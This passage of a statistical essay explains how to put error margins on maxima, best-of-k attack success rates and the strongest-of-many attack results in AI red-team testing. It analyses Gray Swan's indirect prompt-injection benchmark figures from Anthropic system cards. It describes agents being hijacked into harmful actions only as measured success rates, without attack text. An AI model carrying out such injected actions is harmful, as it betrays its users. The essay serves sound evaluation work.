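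P(f − E f > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2v)).

Changing a score can lower the maximum only if that score is the largest, and then by at most 1, so v = 1 and the bound is exp(−t²/2). This bound no longer gets worse as n grows, but its 95% margin is √(2 ln 20) ≈ 2.4, more than twice the length of the scale.

#### Differences bounded with high probability

For uniform scores, large changes in the maximum require all the other scores to be low, which almost never happens. Combes (2015), in *An extension of McDiarmid's inequality*, allows for such cases. Let Y be a set of possible samples that contains the actual sample with probability 1 − p. The statistic f needs to have limited differences only within Y: for any two samples in Y, the values of f may differ by at most the sum of the c_i over the inputs on which the samples differ. Outside Y, f can behave in any way at all. Write m for the expected value of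 f given that the sample is in Y. Then for t at least p × (c_1 + … + c_n),

P(f − m ≥ t) ≤ p + exp(−2(t − p(c_1 + … + c_n))² / (c_1² + … + c_n²)).

The proof replaces f with a function that agrees with it on Y and has bounded differences everywhere, then applies McDiarmid's inequality to the replacement. The first p covers samples outside Y. The other term containing p accounts for the difference between m and the replacement's expected value.

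The margin is around m because f may not concentrate around its overall expected value. Combes gives the example of n fair coin flips where f is 2^n if every flip gives 0, and 0 otherwise. Its expected value is 1, but it is almost always 0. On a 0-to-1 scale, m and the overall expected value differ by at most 2p, so the difference matters little for safety scores when p is small.

For 1,000 uniform scores, let Y contain the samples whose maximum is at least 0.99. The chance that a sample falls outside Y is 0.99^1000, or 0.004%. Within Y, the maximum can change by at most 0.01, so every c_i can be 0.01 instead of 1, and the one-sided 95% margin drops from 38.7 to 0.39. The bound is no longer empty, but it is pointless because the tester already knows from the definition of Y that the maximum lies between 0.99 and 1 in 99.996% of runs.

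Changing the threshold doesn't avoid this. If Y requires the sample to contain enough high scores, raising any one score keeps the sample in Y and can move the maximum from its lowest value in Y to its highest. Each c_i must therefore be at least as large as the range of the maximum within Y. The margin is at least √(n ln 20 / 2) times that range, so it is always wider than the interval the tester started with. Combes's extension is more useful for statistics such as averages with rare exceptions, where the constants within Y can be of order 1/n.

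#### Self-bounding functions

Another refinement applies to statistics that Boucheron and colleagues call self-bounding. Leaving out any one input must lower the statistic by between 0 and 1, and the n separate reductions must add up to no more than the statistic. The maximum of scores between 0 and 1 is self-bounding because only leaving out the largest score has any effect, and the reduction M − M_2 can't exceed M.

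A self-bounding statistic has a variance no greater than its expected value. This bound is useful for counts, such as the number of distinct values in a sample of n. McDiarmid's constants limit the variance of that number only to n/4, which can be much larger than its expected value. If a self-bounding count has an expected value of 10,000, its standard deviation is at most 100, or 1% of the expected value.

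The expected value of a maximum on a 0-to-1 scale is at most 1, so there is no comparable gain. A number between 0 and 1 is never smaller than its square, and this fact alone gives Var(M) ≤ E M × (1 − E M). This bound is tighter than the self-bounding result. For the uniform scores, the self-bounding limit on the variance is 0.999, this second limit is 0.001, and the Efron–Stein limit is 0.000002.

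The tail bounds are just as weak. With μ = E M, the self-bounding property limits the chance that M reaches a level a above μ to

(μ/a)^a × exp(a − μ).

Markov's inequality bounds the chance that the maximum M is at least a by μ/a, where μ is E M. When a is at most 1, this bound is never larger than the self-bounding inequality's. If μ is 0.01, Markov's inequality caps the chance of a maximum of 1 at 1%, and the self-bounding inequality caps it at 2.7%. For the lower tail, the self-bounding inequality caps the chance that the largest of 1,000 uniform scores is 0 at 37%, although the actual chance is zero.

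### Why the bootstrap fails

A tester without a usable formula may use the bootstrap, which means drawing n scores with replacement from the n observed ones, recomputing the statistic, and repeating this thousands of times. A 95% percentile interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the recomputed values. The method works well for averages of reasonably large samples, but it fails for the maximum, even with a larger sample.

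No bootstrap resample can contain a score higher than the observed maximum. A resample misses the highest score only if all n draws miss it, so it includes that score with probability 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63% for large n. *When the bootstrap doesn't work* (2017) gives the corresponding figures for a minimum, where 63.2% of resamples have the lowest observation as their minimum and 23.3% have the second lowest. For a maximum, the percentile interval runs from the fourth-largest score to the largest, however big the sample is.

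That interval has poor coverage in both examples. With 1,000 uniform scores, the nominal 95% interval contains E M about 61% of the time and never contains the true worst case of 1. In the coin-toss example, it contains E M, which is 0.5, only 49% of the time. If no attempt succeeded, the interval has zero width, as the interval for an average does. With four or more successes, it also has zero width, with both ends at 1, because over 97.5% of resamples then include at least one success.

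*Some Asymptotic Theory for the Bootstrap* (Bickel and Freedman, 1981) gives counter-examples of this sort and proves that the bootstrap works for many other statistics. *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (Horowitz, 2018) presents one with uniform data. The sample maximum has no chance of exactly equalling the upper limit of the distribution. The bootstrap uses the observed maximum in place of that limit, and the maximum of a resample equals it 63% of the time. *Resampling Fewer Than n Observations* (Bickel, Gotze and van Zwet, 1997) explains why more data doesn't help. The bootstrap distribution of an extreme depends on where the few most extreme observations fell. A larger sample moves them closer to the limit, but there are still only a few of them, and their relative spacing is as random as before.

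Their remedy is to draw m scores at a time, with m growing much more slowly than n. Horowitz describes a version that draws without replacement, so each subsample is a genuine sample of size m from the population. This gives the distribution of the largest of m scores, which the tester must then convert to that of the largest of n. The conversion depends on how fast the spread of the largest score shrinks as n grows. It shrinks in proportion to 1/n for uniform scores and 1/√(log n) for Gaussian ones. Extreme value theory can supply the rate if the upper tail is regular enough. However, if all 1,000 verdicts are 0, every subsample is also all zeros, and the estimated uncertainty is again zero.

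Some published toxicity figures rely on resampling of this kind. For text generated without a prompt, *RealToxicityPrompts* collected a pool of 10,000 outputs per model. It then estimated the expected maximum toxicity for a given number of generations, up to 10,000, by drawing that many outputs from the pool with replacement and repeating this 1,000 times. At 100 generations, each sample is 1% of the pool's size, close to what Bickel and colleagues recommend. At 10,000, the procedure is an ordinary bootstrap, and no estimate can exceed the toxicity of the worst output in the pool.

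*Cedille* (2022), which introduced a French language model, followed the procedure closely but used a different toxicity classifier. At 100 generations, the expected maximum was 0.48 for Cedille, 0.41 for another French model and between 0.54 and 0.64 for three other models. At 10,000 generations, only the two French models had an expected maximum below 1. If the pools were again 10,000 outputs, the comparison at 10,000 generations depends on a handful of outputs from each model, so the result at 100 generations is much better evidence that the French models are less toxic.

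The bootstrap becomes usable again when the reported statistic averages many maxima. *Bootstrapping Estimators based on the Block Maxima Method* (2024) studies estimators that divide a data series into blocks and use each block's maximum. Resampling the maxima of separate blocks works because each block counts as one observation among many. If the blocks overlap, resampling their maxima gives inconsistent results, but the paper proves that a modified scheme that resamples larger stretches of data together is valid.

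## Best-of-k success rates averaged over prompts

A best-of-k success rate is an average of maxima, one for each prompt. Averaging makes a useful error margin possible, though not when each attempt counts as a separate input. Suppose a tester makes 100 attempts at each of 200 prompts and reports the share of prompts with at least one success. One attempt can turn a prompt from a failure into a success and so change the rate by 1/200. With all 20,000 attempts as inputs, the squared constants in McDiarmid's inequality add up to 20,000/200² = 0.5. The two-sided 95% margin is then √(0.5 × ln 40 / 2) = 0.96, or 96 percentage points either side, which rules out almost nothing.

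An input in the theorem can be any random object, so the whole list of 100 verdicts on one prompt can count as one input instead of 100. This leaves 200 inputs. Replacing an entire list still changes the rate by at most 1/200, so the squares of these bounds add up to 200/200² = 0.005 and the margin is 9.6 points.

Both margins are correct. The wide one adds up a possible change of 1/200 in the rate for each of the 100 attempts at a prompt, although the prompt contributes only a single 0 or 1 to the average. The tester can use the narrow one by treating each prompt's list of attempts as a single input, because the theorem requires only that the inputs be independent. Attempts within a list can then depend on each other, so the 9.6-point margin still holds if an attacker adjusts each attempt after seeing earlier ones fail on the same prompt. It may not hold if the attacker uses what it learned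 from one prompt on the next.

For m prompts, the grouped margin is √(ln(2/δ)/(2m)), whatever the value of k. Treating each attempt as a separate input makes it √k times wider. The margin bounds the distance between the reported rate and its expected value. If attempts are independent, that expected value is the average of 1 − (1 − p)^k over prompts, which is what a best-of-k rate is meant to estimate. The grouped margin is still wide when there are few prompts. For the 40% ASR@4 in the five-prompt table, it is 61 points.

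### Estimating success within k from n attempts

A tester who has made 100 attempts at each prompt may want to know the success rate within 10 attempts. Chen and colleagues' pass@k estimator uses all 100 to calculate this, whereas using only the first 10 would waste the other 90.

Suppose s of the n attempts at a prompt succeeded, and write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items from n. Of the C(n, k) possible groups of k attempts, C(n − s, k) contain only failures. The share of groups with at least one success is therefore

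1 − C(n − s, k)/C(n, k).

*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) has a short proof that this estimator is unbiased. Any group of k attempts, chosen without looking at the verdicts, contains a success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^k. The expected value of the average over all groups is therefore also 1 − (1 − p)^k, even though the groups overlap.

In the five-prompt table, prompt 3 had one success in four attempts. Three of the six pairs of attempts contain only failures, so its estimated chance of success within two attempts is 0.5. Prompt 5 had three successes, so every pair contains at least one and its estimate is 1. The other three prompts had no successes, so their estimates are 0. The estimated ASR@2 is therefore (0.5 + 1)/5 = 30%, between the 20% for one attempt and the 40% for four.

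*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) shows that putting the observed rate s/n into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives an estimate that is too low on average when k > 1. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so overestimating p raises the result by less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. If p is 0.01 and the tester makes 100 attempts, the true chance of success within 100 attempts is 63%, but the estimate averages 47%, which understates the risk in a safety test.

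*Pass@K Policy Optimization* proves that no unbiased estimator of the best-of-k success rate exists when the number of attempts per prompt, n, is smaller than k. The expected value of any statistic of n verdicts is a polynomial in p of degree at most n, while 1 − (1 − p)^k has degree k. A tester who wants to estimate the rate for k = 1,000 from 100 attempts per prompt must therefore make further assumptions, for instance by fitting a curve.

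### Two bounds for a single prompt

To apply McDiarmid's inequality to one prompt's estimate, we need to know the most that one attempt can change it. Raising the number of successes from s to s + 1 raises the estimate by C(n − s − 1, k − 1)/C(n, k). This increase is largest when s = 0, where it equals k/n, the share of groups that include any given attempt. For k = 1 the maximum is 1/n, as for an ordinary average, and McDiarmid's inequality gives its tightest bound. For k = n it is 1, because the only group is the whole sample and the estimate is the sample maximum, so the inequality gives no useful bound.

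With c_i = k/n for all n attempts, the squares sum to k²/n, so the probability that the estimate exceeds its expected value by at least t is at most exp(−2nt²/k²). For n = 1,000, k = 10 and t = 0.1, this bound is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82.

Hoeffding's 1963 paper contains a better bound for averages over subsets, which statisticians call U-statistics. The argument has three steps:

1. Shuffle the 1,000 attempts, cut them into 100 separate groups of 10, and take the share of groups with a success. This is an average of 100 independent 0-or-1 results, so the usual bound for averages applies to it.
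2. Average that share over all possible shuffles. The result is the estimator above, because every group of 10 turns up equally often.
3. The exponential function curves upwards, so the exponential of an average is never more than the average of the exponentials. The bound on E[exp(λ(f − E f))] for a single shuffle therefore also holds for the average over shuffles, and the rest of the proof is the same as for an ordinary average.

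The resulting bound is exp(−2⌊n/k⌋t²), where ⌊n/k⌋ is n/k rounded down. In the example it is exp(−2) = 0.135. *Concentration Inequalities for U-Statistics* (2017) states the two-sided version, which gives a 95% margin of 13.6 points. McDiarmid's margin is 43 points, √k times as wide.

McDiarmid's bound is looser because it uses the maximum change, k/n, for every attempt, although an attempt can move the estimate that far only if no other attempt on the same prompt succeeded. Hoeffding's bound is still conservative. If the per-attempt success probability is 0.05, which is close to the worst case, the actual chance of overshooting by 0.1 is about 1%.

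The 2017 survey also has a bound that uses the variance of a single group's result. If the true rate within 10 attempts were 1%, this bound would reduce the margin to about 5 points, but the tester would have to know the variance. *Removing the floor from Hoeffding and Bernstein inequalities for finite-population U-statistics* (2026) deals with the rounding when the n draws come without replacement from a finite pool. The rounding matters little when k is far below n.

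*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the estimator's exact variance. Two groups of k chosen at random may share some attempts, and the shared attempts are what make their results vary together. If P(r) is the probability that the groups share exactly r attempts and q = 1 − p, the variance is

P(0)q^(2k) + P(1)q^(2k−1) + … + P(k)q^k − q^(2k).

A tester can put the observed success rate into this formula to get a standard error. As with the bootstrap, the result is zero if no attempt succeeded.

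For a single prompt with independent attempts, the tester doesn't need a concentration inequality. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. This chance rises with p, so the tester can find the exact binomial confidence interval for p and apply the formula to both ends.

### Why k must be far below n

Suppose 1,000 attempts at a prompt all fail. The one-sided 95% upper limit on the per-attempt success probability p is the value at which this would happen 5% of the time, so (1 − p)^1000 = 0.05. The upper limit on the probability of at least one success in k attempts is then 1 − 0.05^(k/1000).

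| k | Estimated success within k | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 0% | 3.0% |
| 100 | 0% | 26% |
| 500 | 0% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0% | 95% |

After a thousand failures, the estimated success rate is 0% both for an attacker with 10 attempts and for one with 1,000. The failures are good evidence that the first attacker will fail, but almost no evidence about the second.

Hoeffding's bound weakens for the same reason. The 1,000 attempts form 10 separate groups at k = 100 and only one when k exceeds 500. The two-sided margin falls below 50 points only with at least eight groups, so n should be at least 8k for a single prompt, and preferably much more.

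*Locally Confident, Globally Stuck* (2026) recommends much less, between 2k and 4k samples per problem. This advice is for averages over a benchmark, where the noise from separate problems partly cancels. At n = 4k, Hoeffding's margin for one prompt is 68 points. Across 200 fixed prompts there are 800 separate groups, and the margin for the average is 4.8 points, or 6.8 points at n = 2k. The recommendation is therefore reasonable for a benchmark average, but it doesn't make the figures for individual prompts reliable.

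Extra attempts also don't reduce the error from sampling prompts. If the target is the average over the population from which the tester drew the 200 prompts, the guaranteed margin stays at 9.6 points however many attempts each prompt gets. Extra attempts give a more precise estimate of how vulnerable these 200 prompts are, but the tester needs more prompts to learn whether they are typical.

### Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark

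The security company Gray Swan tests AI agents for indirect prompt injection, the kind of hijacking that NIST studied, by replaying attacks from its public competitions against newer models. AI developers publish the results as attack success rates within k attempts. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. In most scenarios, a successful attack had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and leave no sign of it in its reply to the user.

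Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, gives results for 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. The scenarios cover coding, tool use and computer use (operating a graphical interface). The attack success rate against Fable 5.1 was 0.1% for a single attempt, rising to 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15.

Anthropic describes these figures as the probability that an attacker finds a successful attack after k attempts. The accompanying text gives no formula or error margins, although the card gives margins for some other scores, such as 90% ± 5% on a test of election integrity. The cards for two earlier models, Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 4.5, also explain k only in words. The best clue to the calculation is in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), the paper behind Gray Swan's previous benchmark, which calculates success at 1, 10 and 100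 queries for each target behaviour. That suggests Anthropic's figures are success rates calculated for each scenario and then averaged over scenarios.

The published counts are 5 successes in 7,124 runs. Four came in the 5,471 runs where Fable 5.1 answered, and one in the 1,653 runs where a safety classifier had routed the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The 7,124 runs average just under four per attack, too few to estimate success within 10 attempts for any one attack. The k attempts are therefore probably different attacks on the same scenario, since each scenario has about 190 runs on average.

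If the five successes fell in five different scenarios with equal numbers of runs, the subset estimator would give about 0.7% at k = 10 and 1% at k = 15, in line with the published figures. Putting the overall rate of 5/7,124 into 1 − (1 − p)^k gives about the same values. The two methods nearly coincide when there are so few successes, so we can't tell from this model's results which one Gray Swan used.

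### Scenarios, attacks or runs

The margin of error for these figures depends mainly on the unit of sampling.

| Unit of sampling | Number | 95% margin or interval | What it allows for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario | 37 | ± 22 points, for any k | a different choice of scenarios |
| Attack | 1,804 | ± 3.2 points, for k = 1 | a different choice of attacks on these scenarios |
| Run | 7,124 | 0.02% to 0.16%, for k = 1 | chance in the model's responses to these attacks |

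The first two rows use McDiarmid's inequality, treating all the runs on a scenario, or all the runs of an attack, as one input. The last row is the exact binomial interval for 5 successes in 7,124 runs. The distance from the estimate to its upper end is less than a hundredth of the 22-point margin, but the interval applies only to a much narrower question.

The attack row applies only to k = 1. Each scenario has about 49 attacks, enough for three separate groups of 15. If the attacks are spread evenly, the whole benchmark has 111 such groups, and Hoeffding's margin at k = 15 is about 13 points.

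The scenarios and attacks are not strictly random samples, because people designed the scenarios and Gray Swan selected attacks that had worked against several other models. The 22-point and 13-point margins are therefore best read as a warning that 37 scenarios are too few to guarantee much about others. The run-level interval is the most defensible of the three, if it is applied only to these attacks on these scenarios.

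Dziemian and colleagues report that 4.82% of attempts in the competition's tool-use scenarios succeeded, with a 95% interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. An interval that narrow must treat each attempt as an independent draw. But the attempts came from 464 people and covered no more than 18 scenarios, and a few people contributed a large share of the successes. A new competition with other participants and scenarios could easily produce a rate well outside the interval. Dziemian and colleagues also ran each benchmark attack only once against each model, and found that attacks often failed when repeated on the model they had originally succeeded against. They recommend running each attack several times and bootstrapping the results.

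### The effect of unequal prompts

For a given average success probability, the best-of-k rate is lower when the probability varies across prompts than when it is the same for all of them, as in the earlier example of five prompts with an average rate of 20%. This happens because the best-of-k rate flattens as the success probability rises, which also biases the shortcut estimator. The published figures let us check how large the effect is.

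| Model and benchmark | Rate at k = 1 | Larger k | Rate at larger k if all prompts were alike | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5, September 2026 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| GPT 5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, previous benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |

Rounding doesn't explain the gaps. A rate reported as 0.6% could be as low as 0.55%, but even that would imply 7.9% at k = 15. The effect is clearest at k = 100. If every prompt had a success probability of 4.7%, almost all would have at least one success in 100 attempts, but more than a third had none. The July figures are from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, and those for Opus 4.5 are from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

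The Fable 5 row doesn't match other figures in the same section, where Anthropic gives per-run success rates of 1.13% when an older model answered and 1.43% when Fable 5 did. These are about twice the row's 0.6% at k = 1. One possible reason is that the k = 1 figure weights every scenario equally while the per-run rates give more weight to scenarios with more attacks, but Anthropic doesn't explain the difference. If every prompt were equally likely to succeed, the higher rate would imply about 17% at k = 15, so the gap would be even larger.

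The results for Fable 5.1 by type of task also suggest that some prompts are more vulnerable than others. At k = 15, attacks succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and 0.0% in tool use. Since there were successes in both computer use and coding, the five successes came from at least two scenarios and at most five. Attacks therefore succeeded at least once in between 5% and 14% of the 37 scenarios, which is the success rate for an attacker who gets about 190 attempts.

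Putting the overall success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k overestimates ASR@k when success rates differ between prompts. Applying the formula to each prompt's observed rate and averaging the results underestimates it, because the observed rates vary by chance. The subset estimator avoids both errors, but it requires the number of attempts and successes for each prompt. Publishing those counts would let readers compute ASR@k for any k up to the number of attempts.

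For a given average success probability, differences between prompts can only lower the average best-of-k rate, so an upper limit on the average probability gives a valid upper limit on ASR@k. For Fable 5.1, the exact interval's upper limit on the success rate per run is 0.16%. If the runs were spread evenly over the scenarios, the success rate within 15 independent attempts is at most 2.4% on these scenarios and attacks, which is a much more useful guarantee than 1.0% plus or minus 13 or 22 points.

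Unequal prompts can also make two models look similar on one measure and different on another. In a separate test in the September card, an automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. Without extra safeguards, 9.26% of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 and 2.68% against Opus 5, more than a threefold difference. But the attacker succeeded at least once in 31 of the 40 scenarios (78%) against Fable 5.1 and in 27 (68%) against Opus 5. If each model had the same per-attempt success rate in every scenario, both of these best-of-200 rates would be above 99%. Each has a grouped margin of 21 points, so they are weak evidence of a difference on coding scenarios in general.

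### One model, two versions of the benchmark

Claude Opus 5 took Gray Swan's benchmark twice. In the July card, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. In the September card the figure was 4.8%, and the single-attempt rate had doubled from 0.2% to 0.4%. Both cards evaluate the same model, but the test had changed in several ways:

| | July 2026 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | 28 | 37 |
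| Attacks | 1,130 | 1,804 |
| Safety classifiers | no additional safeguards | standard blocking classifiers on, with some requests passed to an older model |
| Opus 5 at k = 1 | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| Opus 5 at k = 15 | 2.0% | 4.8% |

The new material came from recent competitions. Models that competitors have attacked directly tend to do worse on the resulting attacks, so Anthropic leaves them out of the comparison. In September it dropped some older models for this reason, which allowed it to use nine scenarios and 670 attacks on the remaining models.

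The new scenarios could account for the whole increase. If the published rate is a plain average over scenarios and the rate on the original 28 did not change, the nine new ones would need to average about 13.5% at k = 15 to raise the overall rate from 2.0% to 4.8%. That is high for Opus 5 but not implausible, given how much scenarios differ.

The classifiers may also have contributed, since they pass some requests to Opus 4.8, which scored 5.5% on the July version. To be the only cause, however, they would have had to send roughly four in five runs to the older model. Anthropic doesn't report this share for Opus 5 on this benchmark, but it was 23% for Fable 5.1 and 60% for Fable 5. The harder set of scenarios and attacks therefore probably caused at least part of the rise. It could also help explain why Fable 5 scored 6.5% in September when Mythos 5, the version of Fable 5 with fewer safeguards,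 scored 2.6% in July.

Of the margins calculated from either run, only the very wide one that treats scenarios as the unit of sampling would have given a reader reason to expect the change. The interval for runs describes what would happen if Gray Swan repeated the same attacks on the same scenarios under the same setup. The July and September figures for Opus 5 have different targets, so the difference between them is not evidence that the model became less robust. Comparisons within one version are more reliable because the models face the same scenarios and attacks, though Anthropic notes that other developers' models may run with additional safeguards. In September, the most robust model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% at k = 15, compared with 1.0% for Fable 5.1.

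## The highest rate among several attacks or categories

A tester who reports the strongest of several attacks, or the worst of several harm categories, is reporting the largest of G measured success rates. Each rate is fairly stable, so McDiarmid's inequality gives a useful margin around the expected value of that maximum. However, this expected value can be well above every true rate.

An attack's observed rate is the share of the n prompts on which it succeeded, with one attempt per prompt. Its true rate is the expected value of that share when the tester draws the prompts at random from a larger population. H is the highest observed rate.

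### The same prompts under every attack

Suppose a tester tries 50 attacks on the same 200 prompts. The 50 verdicts on one prompt can count as a single input, as the list of attempts did for a best-of-k rate. Replacing a prompt changes each attack's rate by at most 1/200, so no attack's new rate can exceed the old maximum by more than 1/200. The same argument in reverse limits how far the maximum can fall. Every c_i is therefore 1/n, and

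P(H − E H ≥ t) ≤ exp(−2nt²).

This bound is the same as the one for a single average, regardless of the number of attacks. With 200 prompts, the one-sided 95% margin is 8.7 points for one attack or a thousand. The bound holds even if the attacks tend to succeed on the same prompts, because the theorem requires independence only between prompts.

Learning theory uses the same step to check many candidate classifiers against one set of data. Rinaldo and Jahja study the largest gap between observed and true frequencies over a collection of events. This gap has a sensitivity of 1/n for any collection, even an infinite one.

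The argument works only if the tester fixes the attacks before seeing the prompts. If a search program tunes its attacks on these 200 prompts, replacing one prompt could lead it to a different attack, and H could change by much more than 1/200.

### A stable number in the wrong place

Suppose all 50 attacks have a true rate of 10% and succeed or fail independently. Each observed rate has a standard deviation of 2.1 points, and the highest of the 50 averages about 15%. The highest rate has a standard deviation of only about 1 point, so a tester who repeated the whole test on fresh prompts would probably get about 15% again and not discover that this is 5 points too high.

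E H can't be lower than the highest true rate, because H is at least the observed rate of the attack that is truly strongest. To see how much higher it can be, let Z_g be the observed rate of attack g minus its true rate. Boucheron and colleagues bound the expected value of the largest Z_g in three steps:

1. The exponential function curves upwards, so for any positive λ, exp(λ E[max Z_g]) is at most E[exp(λ max Z_g)].
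2. The exponential of the largest term is one of the G exponentials, so it is at most their sum. By Hoeffding's lemma each of them has an expected value of at most exp(λ²/(8n)), which makes the total at most G exp(λ²/(8n)).
3. Taking logarithms and dividing by λ gives E[max Z_g] ≤ (ln G)/λ + λ/(8n). The right-hand side is smallest at λ = √(8n ln G), where it equals √(ln G/(2n)).

So E H exceeds the highest true rate by at most √(ln G/(2n)), no matter how the attacks depend on each other. For 50 attacks and 200 prompts, this limit is 9.9 points. The actual excess in the example is about half that, because Hoeffding's lemma allows for the largest possible variance. A variant that uses the actual variance lowers the limit to 6.6 points.

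| Attacks tested on 200 prompts | Average of the highest observed rate, if every true rate is 10% | Upper limit from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.2% | 14.2% |
| 5 | 12.5% | 16.3% |
| 10 | 13.4% | 17.6% |
| 50 | 15.1% | 19.9% |
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 23.1% |

If two attacks have equal true rates and their verdicts have variances σ₁² and σ₂², *Valuing Winners* (2026) gives the excess as approximately √((σ₁² + σ₂²)/(2πn)), which is the 1.2 points in the first row.

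The excess falls in proportion to 1/√n, so bringing it below 1 point with 50 equal attacks would take about 4,600 prompts.

The excess shrinks if the attacks tend to succeed on the same prompts. With a correlation of 0.5 between every pair of observed rates, it drops from 5 points to between 3 and 4. It almost disappears if one attack succeeds far more often than the rest, because chance then has little effect on which attack has the highest observed rate.

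Capability leaderboards have the same problem, with models in place of attacks. In early 2026, the top two of 173 entries on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software engineering tasks, were tied at 79.2%. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate that selection inflated this score by 0.9 points. The general formula gives an upper bound of 7.2 points, but most of the entries were too far behind to compete for first place. An inflation of 0.9 points still matters, because 7 of the 13 increases in the top score during 2025 were smaller. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest on a benchmark of only 50 tasks.

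### Separate prompts for each category

Harm categories usually have their own prompts, since a request about fraud doesn't test for self-harm. Suppose there are 50 categories with 200 prompts each, or 10,000 prompts in all. Replacing a prompt changes only its own category's rate, so H still changes by at most 1/200. But if each prompt counts as an input, the squared constants add up to 10,000/200² = 0.25, and the one-sided 95% margin is 61 points. With G categories, the margin is √G times the margin for one category.

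Michel Talagrand's inequality for convex functions removes the dependence on G. It applies to a function f of independent scores between 0 and 1 that has two properties:

- f is convex. The highest rate is convex because each category's rate is a linear function of the scores, and the largest of several linear functions is convex.
- f changes by at most L times the Euclidean distance between two sets of scores, which is the square root of the sum of their squared differences. For an average of n scores, L is 1/√n. Taking the highest of several such averages doesn't increase L.

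In a version that Boucheron and colleagues prove for deviations above the expected value, the bound is

P(f − E f > t) ≤ exp(−t²/(2L²)).

With L² = 1/200, the margin is 17 points for any number of categories. Talagrand's original version covers deviations from the median in both directions, with somewhat weaker constants.

The bound does not depend on the number of categories because the proof uses only how far each score could lower H in the run that occurred. Lowering a score can reduce H only if the prompt belongs to the leading category. There are 200 such prompts, each can reduce H by at most 1/200, and the squares of these limits add up to 1/200. McDiarmid's inequality also includes constants for the other 9,800 prompts, because each of them could change H under some other combination of scores.

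When the categories are the same size, grouping works even better. The tester can treat the first prompts of all the categories as one input, the second prompts as another, and so on. This gives 200 independent inputs, each of which changes every category's rate by at most 1/200, so McDiarmid's inequality gives the same 8.7 points as for shared prompts. Talagrand's inequality is more useful when the prompts can't be grouped this way, for instance if categories overlap because one prompt counts under both "fraud" and "requests in Spanish".

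No method can make up for categories that are too small. With one prompt per category, H is the largest of G single scores, and even the grouped margin is wider than the scale. If category sizes differ, L is the smallest size. Small categories are also more likely to have the highest rate by chance, because their rates vary more.

### Margins around the true rates

All these margins are centered on E H, so even the narrowest doesn't remove the selection bias. A union bound avoids the problem by covering every true rate at once. The chance that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their separate chances. If each of 50 categories has at most a 0.1% chance of an error larger than t, the chance of any such error is at most 5%. Setting Hoeffding's bound exp(−2nt²) equal to 0.001 gives t = 13 points. This holds whether prompts are shared or separate, because the events don't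 need to be independent.

| Method, for 50 categories of 200 prompts | One-sided 95% margin | What the margin surrounds |
|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid, each prompt as an input | 61 points | expected highest rate |
| Talagrand's convex inequality | 17 points | expected highest rate |
| McDiarmid, one prompt from each category as an input | 8.7 points | expected highest rate |
| Hoeffding with a union bound | 13 points | all 50 true rates |

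Going from 1 category to 50 widens Hoeffding's margin only from 8.7 to 13 points, because the margin depends on the logarithm of the number of categories. For a finite list of attacks, the union bound also gives a smaller margin than learning theory's two-step method, which would add the 9.9-point allowance for selection to McDiarmid's 8.7 points.

An upper limit on the highest true rate doesn't need a union bound. The category with the highest true rate is fixed in advance, though the tester doesn't know which it is. With 95% probability, its true rate is at most 8.7 points above its own observed rate, which can't exceed the highest observed rate, H. A tester who reports a maximum of 15% can therefore state with 95% confidence that no category has a true rate above 23.7%. The same argument works with the exact binomial limit, which is about 20% for 30 successes in 200.

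The adjustment for selection matters for the opposite claim, that the leading attack is as strong as it looks. If a single attack chosen in advance succeeds on 30 of 200 prompts, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its true rate is 11%. But when 50 independent attacks each have a true rate of 10%, at least one of them succeeds on 30 or more prompts in over half of tests. Dividing the 5% error probability among the 50 attacks lowers the exact limit to about 8%, below the true rate of 10%.

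This adjustment treats all 50 attacks as equal contenders for the highest rate, so the interval is wider than necessary when one attack is clearly ahead. The "zoom correction" in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024) makes a smaller adjustment when fewer attacks are close to the leader, and its interval approaches the ordinary one as the lead grows. It is the better choice for a tester who only wants to make a claim about the leading attack.

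### Measuring the winner on fresh prompts

Another remedy is to choose the strongest attack using half of the prompts and measure its rate on the other half. The second half played no part in the choice, so the rate measured there is an unbiased estimate of the chosen attack's true rate. With 100 prompts for measurement, Hoeffding's one-sided 95% margin is 12.2 points, slightly narrower than the union bound's 13. By these two formulas, an even split gives the narrower margin whenever the number of attacks, G, exceeds 1/δ, which is 20 at the 95% level.

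Splitting also works when the tester can't count the attacks. An automated search may adapt each new attack to earlier results, so it could have tried more attacks than it did, and a union bound over only the attacks it tried isn't valid. Testing the final attack on fresh prompts gives a valid margin however the search found that attack.

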